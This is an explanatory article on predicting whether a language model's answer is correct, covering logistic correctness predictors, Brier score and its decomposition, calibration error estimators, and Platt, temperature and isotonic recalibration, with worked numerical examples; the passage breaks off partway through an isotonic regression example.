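# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct: logistic predictors, Platt scaling and calibration drift

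## What a correctness predictor is and how one is built

A large language model's wrong answers often look much like its right ones. A correctness predictor is a separate statistical model, usually much smaller, that estimates the probability that a given answer is correct. Researchers also call it an assessor, a surrogate or a correctness model. The language model that produced the answers is called the target model.

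The simplest correctness predictors have a few adjustable numbers, which an ordinary computer can fit in seconds from a record of the target model's past answers. Keeping them accurate is harder, because developers update and replace language models every few months, which leaves a predictor fitted to the old model assigning probabilities to the new model's answers.

### The task

Each case consists of a question, an answer from the target model and a correctness label, which is 1 if a grader marked the answer correct and 0 if not. The predictor takes the question, and usually the answer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It never receives the reference answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, define the target as the probability that a response is correct, given the question and the response. They call any system that estimates this probability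 a correctness model, from a simple prompt to a fine-tuned language model.

Any single answer is either correct or not, so the probability describes the group of answers that have the same values for the predictor's inputs. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct. Two predictors that use different information can both be well calibrated even if one assigns an answer 0.6 and the other assigns it 0.9.

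### Collecting and grading answers

Building a correctness predictor starts with a set of questions with known answers. The target model answers each question, and a grader compares its answer with the reference. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps as a short algorithm. The algorithm computes features for every question and answer, then trains a second model to predict the grade from those features. To score a new answer, it computes the same features and feeds them to the trained model.

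How reliable the grades are depends on the task. A program can run generated code against tests or check a mathematical result symbolically, which Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, call exact correctness. Multiple-choice letters and short trivia answers can be checked by exact string match. For free text, where neither method works, one approach counts the words that the answer shares with the reference, or compares the two as numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and accepts the answer above some threshold. Another has a second language model judge the answer against the reference. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected four human grades for each of 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed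 best with people.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used a judging model to decide whether source documents, some of them very long, supported an answer. The judge's labels matched human labels only 74.9% of the time. A detector trained on the judge's labels reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for one trained on human labels, a modest loss given that about a quarter of the judge's labels were wrong. Using the judge's labels for testing distorted the results more. A detector that used the same judging prompt with a few examples added scored 93% on the judge's labels but only 73.8% on human labels.

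A fitted predictor reproduces the frequencies in its labels, including any labelling errors. If a grader flips a share e of the labels at random, answers that are correct with probability p are labelled 1 with probability p(1 − 2e) + e. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore turns a true probability of 0.9 into 0.82 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a similar effect in a text classifier trained on deliberately corrupted labels. With 10%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, the classifier's mean confidence was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below its accuracy, whereas with clean labels it was 6.6 points above. The experiment had only one run per noise level. The data used to adjust the probabilities also contained wrong labels, so their effect can't be separated from that of the wrong training labels.

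Real graders seldom err at random, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that judging models sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A predictor fitted to such grades will learn to give longer answers a higher probability of being correct. A judging model can also grade the same answer differently on a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore repeat the evaluation with several judges and prompts and average the results.

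### Five families of features

A feature is a number computed from the question, the answer or the target model's internal workings. Most published predictors draw on five families.

Question difficulty is the easiest input for a correctness predictor to obtain. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance, counts the logical symbols and mathematical operations in each question, measures its length, and uses these numbers to predict which questions Claude Opus 4.6 gets right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates every question on 18 kinds of demand instead.

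Token log-probabilities come from the target model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of the token it generates is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token.

Measuring agreement means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and counting how many answers match. More repetitions take more compute. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that agreement is only weakly related to correctness.

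The text of the answer contains more information, but a predictor must be larger to use it. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters on questions, answers and grades, and use the probability it assigns to the word "yes" as the prediction.

A hidden-state probe is a classifier that takes as input the target model's hidden states, which are the long vectors of activations the model computes while it generates. The probe in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) has about 5 million parameters and combines the final layer's activations with attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the earlier ones.

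The choice of features often depends on how much access the builder has to the model. A customer who uses a model through an API typically gets no hidden states and may not get log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead run the question and the finished answer through a second, open model and compute the features from that model.

### Why a token probability is not the probability of truth

Suppose the target model generates an answer of three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole sequence is the product:

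0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: −0.105 − 0.223 − 0.693 = −1.022. Because every factor is below 1, long answers get small products whatever their quality, so many predictors divide the sum by the number of tokens. The mean log-probability here is −0.341, which gives a length-normalised probability of e^(−0.341), or about 0.71.

Neither the product, 0.36, nor the length-normalised figure, 0.71, is the chance that the answer is true. Adding a fourth token with probability 0.9, such as a full stop, lowers the product to 0.32 and raises the length-normalised figure to 0.75 without changing what the answer claims.

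A language model's sequence probability measures how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both right but have to split the probability between them. A popular misconception can also be a very likely continuation. Still, Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, find that sequence probability often helps to separate right from wrong answers across the questions of a dataset, though it is a poor guide among several answers to one prompt. It can therefore serve as a feature, but it has to be converted into a probability of correctness.

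### Fitting the predictor

Logistic regression is the standard translation. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and an intercept b, and passes the sum z through a curve called the sigmoid:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z can be any number, and the sigmoid converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1. Inverting the sigmoid gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is called the logit, or log-odds, of p. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88, and a logit of −2 to 0.12. Each weight is therefore the change in the log-odds when its feature increases by one unit.

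An invented predictor, for example, has an intercept of 2, a weight of 3 on the mean log-probability and a weight of −1.5 on a difficulty rating between 0 and 1. For the three-token answer above, if the question is easy and rated 0.2, the logit is 2 − 1.02 − 0.30 = 0.68, and the predicted probability of a correct answer is 0.66. If the question is rated 0.8, the logit falls to −0.22 and the probability to 0.45.

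The formula is the same for any choice of input features. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, use one feature at a time, such as the logarithm of the answer's total token probability, and note that fewer than 100 graded answers can be enough to fit the two parameters this requires. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses a vector of attention measurements. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) starts from five signals about a model's chain of reasoning, but also tries each signal alone and drops the regression whenever a single signal does better.

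Fitting means choosing the weights and intercept that minimise the log loss on the labelled answers. If p is the predicted probability that an answer is correct, the loss is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For a group of answers with identical features, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the fraction that are correct. If 70% are correct, predicting 0.9 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.76, predicting 0.5 gives 0.69, and predicting 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.61.

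Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that with one feature the fitting problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Their derivatives also show that, at the minimum, the differences between labels and predicted probabilities add up to zero. The average prediction on the fitting data therefore equals the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. If the target model got 74% of those answers right, the fitted intercept keeps the average prediction at 0.74. If a better target model then gets 85% right, the intercept stays the same. The new model's features may raise the predictions, but nothing in the formula ensures that their average reaches 0.85.

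### Applying it to unseen answers

A predictor nearly always performs better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones, because some of the patterns it picked up were accidents of that sample. Researchers therefore hold out part of the labelled data and measure performance on that. Xiao and colleagues fit on 70% of each dataset, close to 10,000 answers, and test on 25%. In some of their experiments, they use the remaining 5% to correct the predicted probabilities after fitting. Platt scaling is the best-known way to do this.

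The data must be split into training and test sets by question. When several target models have answered the same question, a random split of the answers would put that question in both sets, and the predictor could score well by memorising which questions are hard. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) avoids this by keeping all models' answers to a question in the same set.

### Before or after the answer

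Some predictors see only the question and run before the target model has produced anything. They use very little compute compared with a call to a large model, and their predictions can be used to skip that call. But they assign the same probability to every answer to a given question. If the target model is right in 20 attempts out of 30, the best possible prediction is 0.67 for all 30, including the 10 wrong ones.

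A predictor that runs after the model has answered can use that answer's log-probabilities, text and hidden states, so it can in principle tell a good attempt from a bad one. However, the compute needed to generate the answer has already been used. Ghasemabadi and Niu's probe also works on partly generated answers, so a system can stop a failing attempt early.

### Origins

The core statistical method predates language models. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt (1999) trained a sigmoid to convert a support vector machine's scores into probabilities.

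Two papers from 2022 brought the idea to modern AI systems. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a language model's predictions of its own correctness, both before and after it answered. For P(True), the model proposed an answer and then gave a probability that it was true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained the model to predict success from the question alone, with labels from 30 sampled answers per question. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor, a separate model trained on test results to estimate how a given system will do on a new problem. They proposed that every deployed AI system should have one.

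### Uses

The most direct use of a correctness predictor is deciding when to abstain. The system shows an answer if its predicted probability of being correct, p, is above some threshold, and withholds the rest for review. The share of answers it accepts without review is its coverage. The threshold can be based on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a review. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a review, accepting an answer makes sense when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p exceeds 0.9. This rule works only if answers with a p of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time, so it can't use a score that ranks answers correctly but isn't calibrated.

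The system can send the question to a stronger model or a person instead of withholding a doubtful answer. With a question-only predictor, it can do this before the first model runs. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) cites earlier work in which a small predictor screened out almost half of a larger model's failures in advance.

The third use is estimating accuracy without labels. The average predicted probability over a batch of new answers estimates the share that is correct. If 1,000 answers average 0.82, about 820 should be right. Ranking the answers well does not make this estimate accurate. If the predictions are eight percentage points too high on average, the estimate is too, and the error can't be detected without labels for the batch.

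## How predicted probabilities are scored

You can't tell from a single graded answer whether its predicted probability was right, so scoring a predictor requires a set of graded answers. The common measures detect different faults in its predictions.

This example uses an invented test set of 100 answers. The predictor assigned 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 were correct. It assigned 0.6 to 30 answers, of which 15 were correct, and 0.3 to 20 answers, of which 5 were correct. The base rate is 0.60, while the average prediction is 0.69. The predictor is too confident at all three levels, but answers with higher predicted probabilities were correct more often.

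### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the correctness label y, over N answers:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An answer given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Of the 50 answers at 0.9, 40 are correct, so together they add 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5. The answers at 0.6 add 7.8 and those at 0.3 add 3.8, for a total of 20.1. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.201. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that assigns 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

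The case for squaring the error comes from one line of calculus. If an answer is correct with true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is

−2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q)

The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The log loss also has this property, but the mean absolute error does not. If q is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.32 and a forecast of 1 has only 0.20, so exaggerating lowers the expected error. The expected Brier scores for the same two forecasts are 0.16 and 0.20.

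Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the score with unjustified zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score for a yes-or-no outcome. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) still uses this scale. It sums the squared errors over all the options of a multiple-choice question, so a uniform guess among four options scores 0.75. Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same scale.

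### Murphy's decomposition

A score of 0.201 combines the predictor's calibration, its ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the variance of the labels. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into these three parts in 1973. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, gives a short derivation.

It starts by grouping the answers by predicted probability. In group k, nₖ answers share the probability pₖ, and a fraction oₖ of them are correct. The mean squared error inside the group is

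(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

which is the squared calibration gap plus the variance of the labels. Averaged over all the groups, that label variance equals the variance of the whole set, ō(1 − ō), where ō is the base rate, minus the spread of the groups' own accuracies around ō. Putting this together gives

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because lower values are better. Resolution is subtracted, so higher values are better.

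| Predicted probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.0245 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.0085 | 0.0475 |

Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.0085 − 0.0475 + 0.24 = 0.201. More than half of the resolution comes from the 20 answers with a predicted probability of 0.3. They are the smallest group, but their accuracy is furthest from the base rate.

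The decomposition also shows how far recalibration can lower the Brier score. Replacing 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with the observed shares of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25 would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.1925, the minimum for any choice of three numbers on these answers. A lower score requires features that divide the answers into groups with accuracies closer to 0 or 1.

### The skill score, and a case where most models failed it

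The uncertainty term, 0.24, is also the Brier score of a forecast that assigns the base rate to every answer. That makes it a natural reference point. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over it:

skill = 1 − Brier / (ō(1 − ō))

For the 100 answers, the skill is 1 − 0.201/0.24, or about 0.16. A perfect predictor has a skill of 1 and the constant forecast has a skill of 0. Skill also equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so it is negative when the calibration error (reliability) is larger than the gain from separating answers (resolution).

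The correction matters most when the target model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If it gets 95% of answers right, a constant forecast of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, so a predictor that scores 0.05 on the same answers does worse than the constant, even though 0.05 looks excellent. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) makes the same point with the example of forecasting rain in a rainforest. It cites a weather-forecasting convention that a skill score above 0.05 is desirable. Its probes reached about 0.2 when predicting which lines of generated code would need editing.

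The reference forecast has a small advantage because it uses the exact base rate, which is known only after grading. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42 on his scale, while a constant forecast of 0.2, which someone might have taken from past records, scored a slightly worse 0.44.

KalshiBench shows that the base rate can be hard to beat. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All the questions resolved after the models' training cutoffs. Each model answered yes or no and gave the probability of "yes" as a number from 0 to 100. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so a constant forecast of 40% scored about 0.24.

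Of the five models, all current in December 2025, only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the baseline forecast, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a skill score of 0.057. Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had skill scores between −0.41 and −0.80, although their accuracy was within about five percentage points of Claude's. The models were forecasting future events, not answering questions with known answers, and they supplied the probabilities themselves, so the result doesn't show how a separate correctness predictor would have done.

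The four negative scores may also make the models look worse than they are. In Nel's tables, GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability of "yes" below 0.5 only once. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer instead. If so, the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times but gave only 42 probabilities below 0.5. Claude's counts nearly match, at 191 and 177. When GPT-5.2 reported more than 90% confidence, its answers were wrong 27.7% of the time, which is clearly overconfident, but much less so than a skill of −0.80 suggests.

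### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, keeps only the calibration part and reports it on the scale of the probabilities. The calculation sorts the answers into M bins by predicted probability. In each bin Bₘ it takes the gap between the share of correct answers, acc, and the mean prediction, conf, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

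ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

With one bin for each of the three probabilities in the example, the result is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, so the predictions are off by nine percentage points on average. Reliability is much smaller because it squares the same gaps.

A predictor can easily get a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a forecast of 0.6 for every answer puts them all in one bin whose mean prediction and accuracy are both 0.6. The ECE is then exactly 0, while the Brier score is 0.24. This can happen by accident. Gros and Devanbu note that Platt scaling sometimes pushes all predictions towards one value, which makes the ECE look excellent but leaves the skill score poor. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence language models express before and after reasoning, reports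 ECE alongside the Brier score and AUROC.

AUROC measures only ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher probability in 1,425 of them and ties in 700, so AUROC is (1,425 + 350)/2,400, or 0.74.

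| Forecast for the 100 answers | Brier | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, as issued | 0.2010 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.2400 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Observed shares: 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.1925 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

AUROC is the same in the first and last rows because changing the probabilities does not change their order. Halving every probability would also leave it at 0.74.

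When questions vary in difficulty, a predictor may score well on all of these measures solely by estimating how hard each question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A question-only predictor given each question's true chance of success had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

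Published calibration figures for the target models are rare. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

The 100-answer example is unusually simple because the predictor outputs only three values. A logistic predictor assigns a slightly different probability to almost every answer, so too few answers have the same probability to measure accuracy at each value. Researchers therefore group nearby probabilities into bins, most often 15 of equal width, and the result depends on where the bin edges fall.

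Wide bins hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.82 to 50 answers, of which 46 are correct, and 0.88 to another 50, of which 39 are correct. The prediction is 0.10 too low for the first group and 0.10 too high for the second. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean prediction and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.10.

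Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true calibration error. They also show that, for any fixed set of bins, the binned error can be 0 when the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. On real data, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 for an image classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

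Binning also affects Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, although the score itself can be computed without bins. Stephenson and colleagues show that when probabilities vary within a bin, the decomposition needs two more terms to equal the exact Brier score: the variance of the probabilities within bins and their covariance with the outcomes. In their example of seasonal sea surface temperature forecasts, omitting these terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

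Narrow bins can inflate ECE instead. When a bin holds few answers, its observed accuracy differs from the prediction by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up rather than cancel out. On 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated predictor that issued 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the proportions of the example would have an average ECE of about 0.054. The 0.09 found above is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks.

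Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They simulated predictions for which they knew the true calibration error, with statistics matched to ten image classifiers. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and no single number suited every dataset. In a separate simulation, detecting a true error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 samples.

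### Better estimators and what they cost

The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, whose edges are chosen so that every bin holds the same number of answers. Predictions often cluster near 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave others nearly empty. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error. But their edges depend on the predictions, so two predictors tested on the same answers get different bins. The bins also become wide where predictions are sparse, and errors can again cancel inside them.

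Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of equal-mass bins. Their method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they checked which of three recalibration methods would be chosen using each estimator. The new estimator led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, while standard ECE did so in three. But the method assumes that accuracy rises with the predicted probability. A correctness predictor that has learned a misleading feature may violate that assumption, and the estimator would then tend to stop at a few wide bins and hide the fault.

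Bias correction subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance alone would produce. The version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, which comes from meteorology, replaces each group's squared gap with

(pₖ − oₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

For the 50 answers at 0.9, the correction subtracts 0.16/49, or 0.0033, from the squared gap of 0.0100. Over all three groups, reliability falls from 0.0085 to about 0.0023, so chance alone would be expected to add nearly three quarters of the apparent calibration error. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is proportional to the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and to the number of bins for the uncorrected one.

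The correction can produce negative estimates, which make no sense for a squared error. The 20 answers at 0.3 now contribute −0.0015, and with an unlucky sample the total can be negative too. Roelofs and colleagues found that the corrected estimate varied more from sample to sample than their own. The proof covers only squared error. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute values, Kumar and colleagues offer a correction that worked well in their experiments but has no guarantee.

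SmoothECE does not use bins. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) starts from a defect in ECE that more data cannot fix. If a predictor assigns 0.5 to every answer and half are correct, its ECE is 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.501 for the correct answers and 0.499 for the wrong ones raises the ECE, computed without bins, to 0.499, although no probability changed by more than 0.001.

SmoothECE starts with the difference between label and prediction for each answer. It computes a weighted average of these differences around every point from 0 to 1. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ, so answers with probabilities near that point count most. The error is the total size of these averages. Widening the curve never increases the error, and the method uses the one σ that equals the error it produces. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, SmoothECE is about 0.02.

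Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is at least half the distance from perfect calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. The distance is roughly the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them calibrated. SmoothECE still takes absolute values, so chance differences in a small sample also increase it.

SmoothECE is also harder to compare across papers, because the smoothing width changes with the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixed the width at 0.05 to stay close to earlier binned results, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that SmoothECE plots made it harder to choose between two recalibration methods, because the plots don't show how well the predictions separate the cases. Memory limits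 also restricted that comparison to 5,000 data points.

Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves consider one bin per value perfectly reasonable for a predictor that outputs only a few distinct probabilities. The 100-answer example is such a case. Its three groups are all overconfident, so smoothing cancels none of the error, and SmoothECE and ordinary ECE are both 0.09. Ordinary bins may also do less harm in practice than the theory suggests. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed measure on trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close.

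## How Platt scaling and isotonic regression work

In the 100-answer example, replacing each predicted probability with the observed share of correct answers removed all of the measured calibration error. That worked because the predictor gave only three different probabilities. A logistic predictor gives almost every answer its own probability, so correcting it takes a function that covers the whole range. This function, called the recalibration map, turns the predictor's score for an answer into a new probability without using the question, the answer or the features. It is fitted to a set of graded answers called the calibration set.

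Platt scaling and isotonic regression are the two standard ways to map a score to a probability that the answer is correct. Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one feature, the score s:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The fit chooses the slope a and intercept b that minimise the log loss on the calibration set. Platt wrote the exponent with the opposite sign, as does *Probability calibration*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn. In that notation, higher scores get higher probabilities when the slope is negative.

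The S-shaped curve follows from an assumption about the scores. Suppose that the scores of correct answers have a normal distribution with mean μ₁, that those of wrong answers have one with mean μ₀, and that both have the variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with score s is correct are the log-odds of the base rate π plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. The terms in s² cancel because the variances are equal, which leaves a straight line in s:

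ln(q / (1 − q)) = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × (s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) + ln(π / (1 − π))

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, give this derivation for a base rate of 0.5. They add that the scores needn't be normal, as long as the ratio of the two densities has the same form as it would if they were. The base rate affects only the intercept, while the slope depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are.

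If the predictor already outputs probabilities, the natural score is the logit of the predicted probability p. The calibrated probability q is then given by ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b, where a is the slope and b is the intercept. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every prediction unchanged. A slope below 1 moves the predictions towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The intercept raises or lowers all the log-odds by the same amount, which corrects predictions that are generally too high or too low.

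The slope can correct a predictor that counts the same evidence several times, an example given by Kull and colleagues. If one signal justifies a probability of 0.7, its odds are 7 to 3. A predictor that treats three copies of the signal as independent cubes those odds and outputs 0.93. A slope of 1/3 restores 0.7.

### The fit to the 100 answers

The logits of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. Minimising the log loss on the 100 labels gives a slope of 0.81 and an intercept of −0.37. For an answer at 0.9, the new logit is 0.81 × 2.20 − 0.37 = 1.41, which is a probability of 0.80.

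At the minimum of the log loss, the corrected probabilities must add up to the number of correct answers. Here they add up to 50 × 0.803 + 30 × 0.490 + 20 × 0.259 = 60.0, matching the 60 correct answers.

| | As issued | Observed share | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 30 answers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 20 answers | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
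| Average | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | 0.2010 | 0.1925 | 0.1926 | 0.1965 |

The fitted curve comes close to all three points, although a curve with two parameters can't in general pass through three points exactly. The ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.006. The slope alone would raise the prediction of 0.3, because it pulls every probability towards 0.5. The intercept more than offsets this, so the combined map lowers every probability above 0.13.

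These gains were measured on the same answers used to fit the curve, so they overstate the improvement on new answers. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 0.19 for the slope and 0.29 for the intercept. Another 100 answers from the same source could easily have produced a slope of 1. With 1,000 answers, the standard errors would shrink to about 0.06 and 0.09.

Platt guarded against small samples by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. If the calibration set has N₊ correct and N₋ wrong answers, the targets are

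t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a correct answer

t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a wrong one

*Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) explains that these target values follow from Bayes' rule with an uninformative prior. They matter most when every correct answer in a small set scores above every wrong one. With labels of 1 and 0, the log loss would then keep falling as the slope grew, and the curve would turn into a jump from 0 to 1. With five correct and five wrong answers, the targets are 0.86 and 0.14, which keep the slope finite. In the 100-answer example, the targets of 0.984 and 0.024 reduce the slope to 0.77 and change none of the corrected probabilities by more than 0.02.

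Lin and colleagues found that Platt's original pseudocode calculated the loss incorrectly and used a search that might not converge, so they published a replacement based on Newton's method.

### Raw probabilities, logits and temperature

Some software applies Platt's curve to the predicted probability itself instead of its logit. Kull and colleagues show that this can make good predictions worse, because no choice of a and b leaves every probability unchanged. For instance, a curve with a slope of 4 and an intercept of −2 leaves 0.5 unchanged and barely changes nearby values, but it turns 0.9 into 0.83.

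*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments. Platt scaling on logits was among the three best maps for binary outcomes, while Platt scaling on probabilities made the predictions worse on one of the three sets of binary tasks. The experiments used tabular and image data and no language models, but the algebra is the same for a correctness predictor.

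Temperature scaling is Platt scaling on the logit with the intercept fixed at 0. It divides every logit by the same temperature T, so the slope is 1/T. The method comes from classifiers with many classes, where dividing all the class scores by T changes the confidence but never the top choice.

The missing intercept limits temperature scaling for a correctness predictor, because 0.5 always stays at 0.5 and the probabilities on either side of it move in opposite directions. The predictor in the example overestimates at all three levels, and the best temperature, about 1.5, corrects only part of this. It lowers 0.9 to 0.81 but raises 0.3 to 0.36, further from the observed 0.25. The average prediction is still 0.65, although only 60% of the answers are correct.

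### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve without assuming a formula for it. It sorts the calibration answers by score and assigns them values r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ that minimise the squared error Σ(yᵢ − rᵢ)². The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact solution by merging neighbours whose values are in the wrong order.

If five answers, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the algorithm uses those labels as its starting values.

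1. The step from the first value to the second, 0 to 1, goes up, so both stay.
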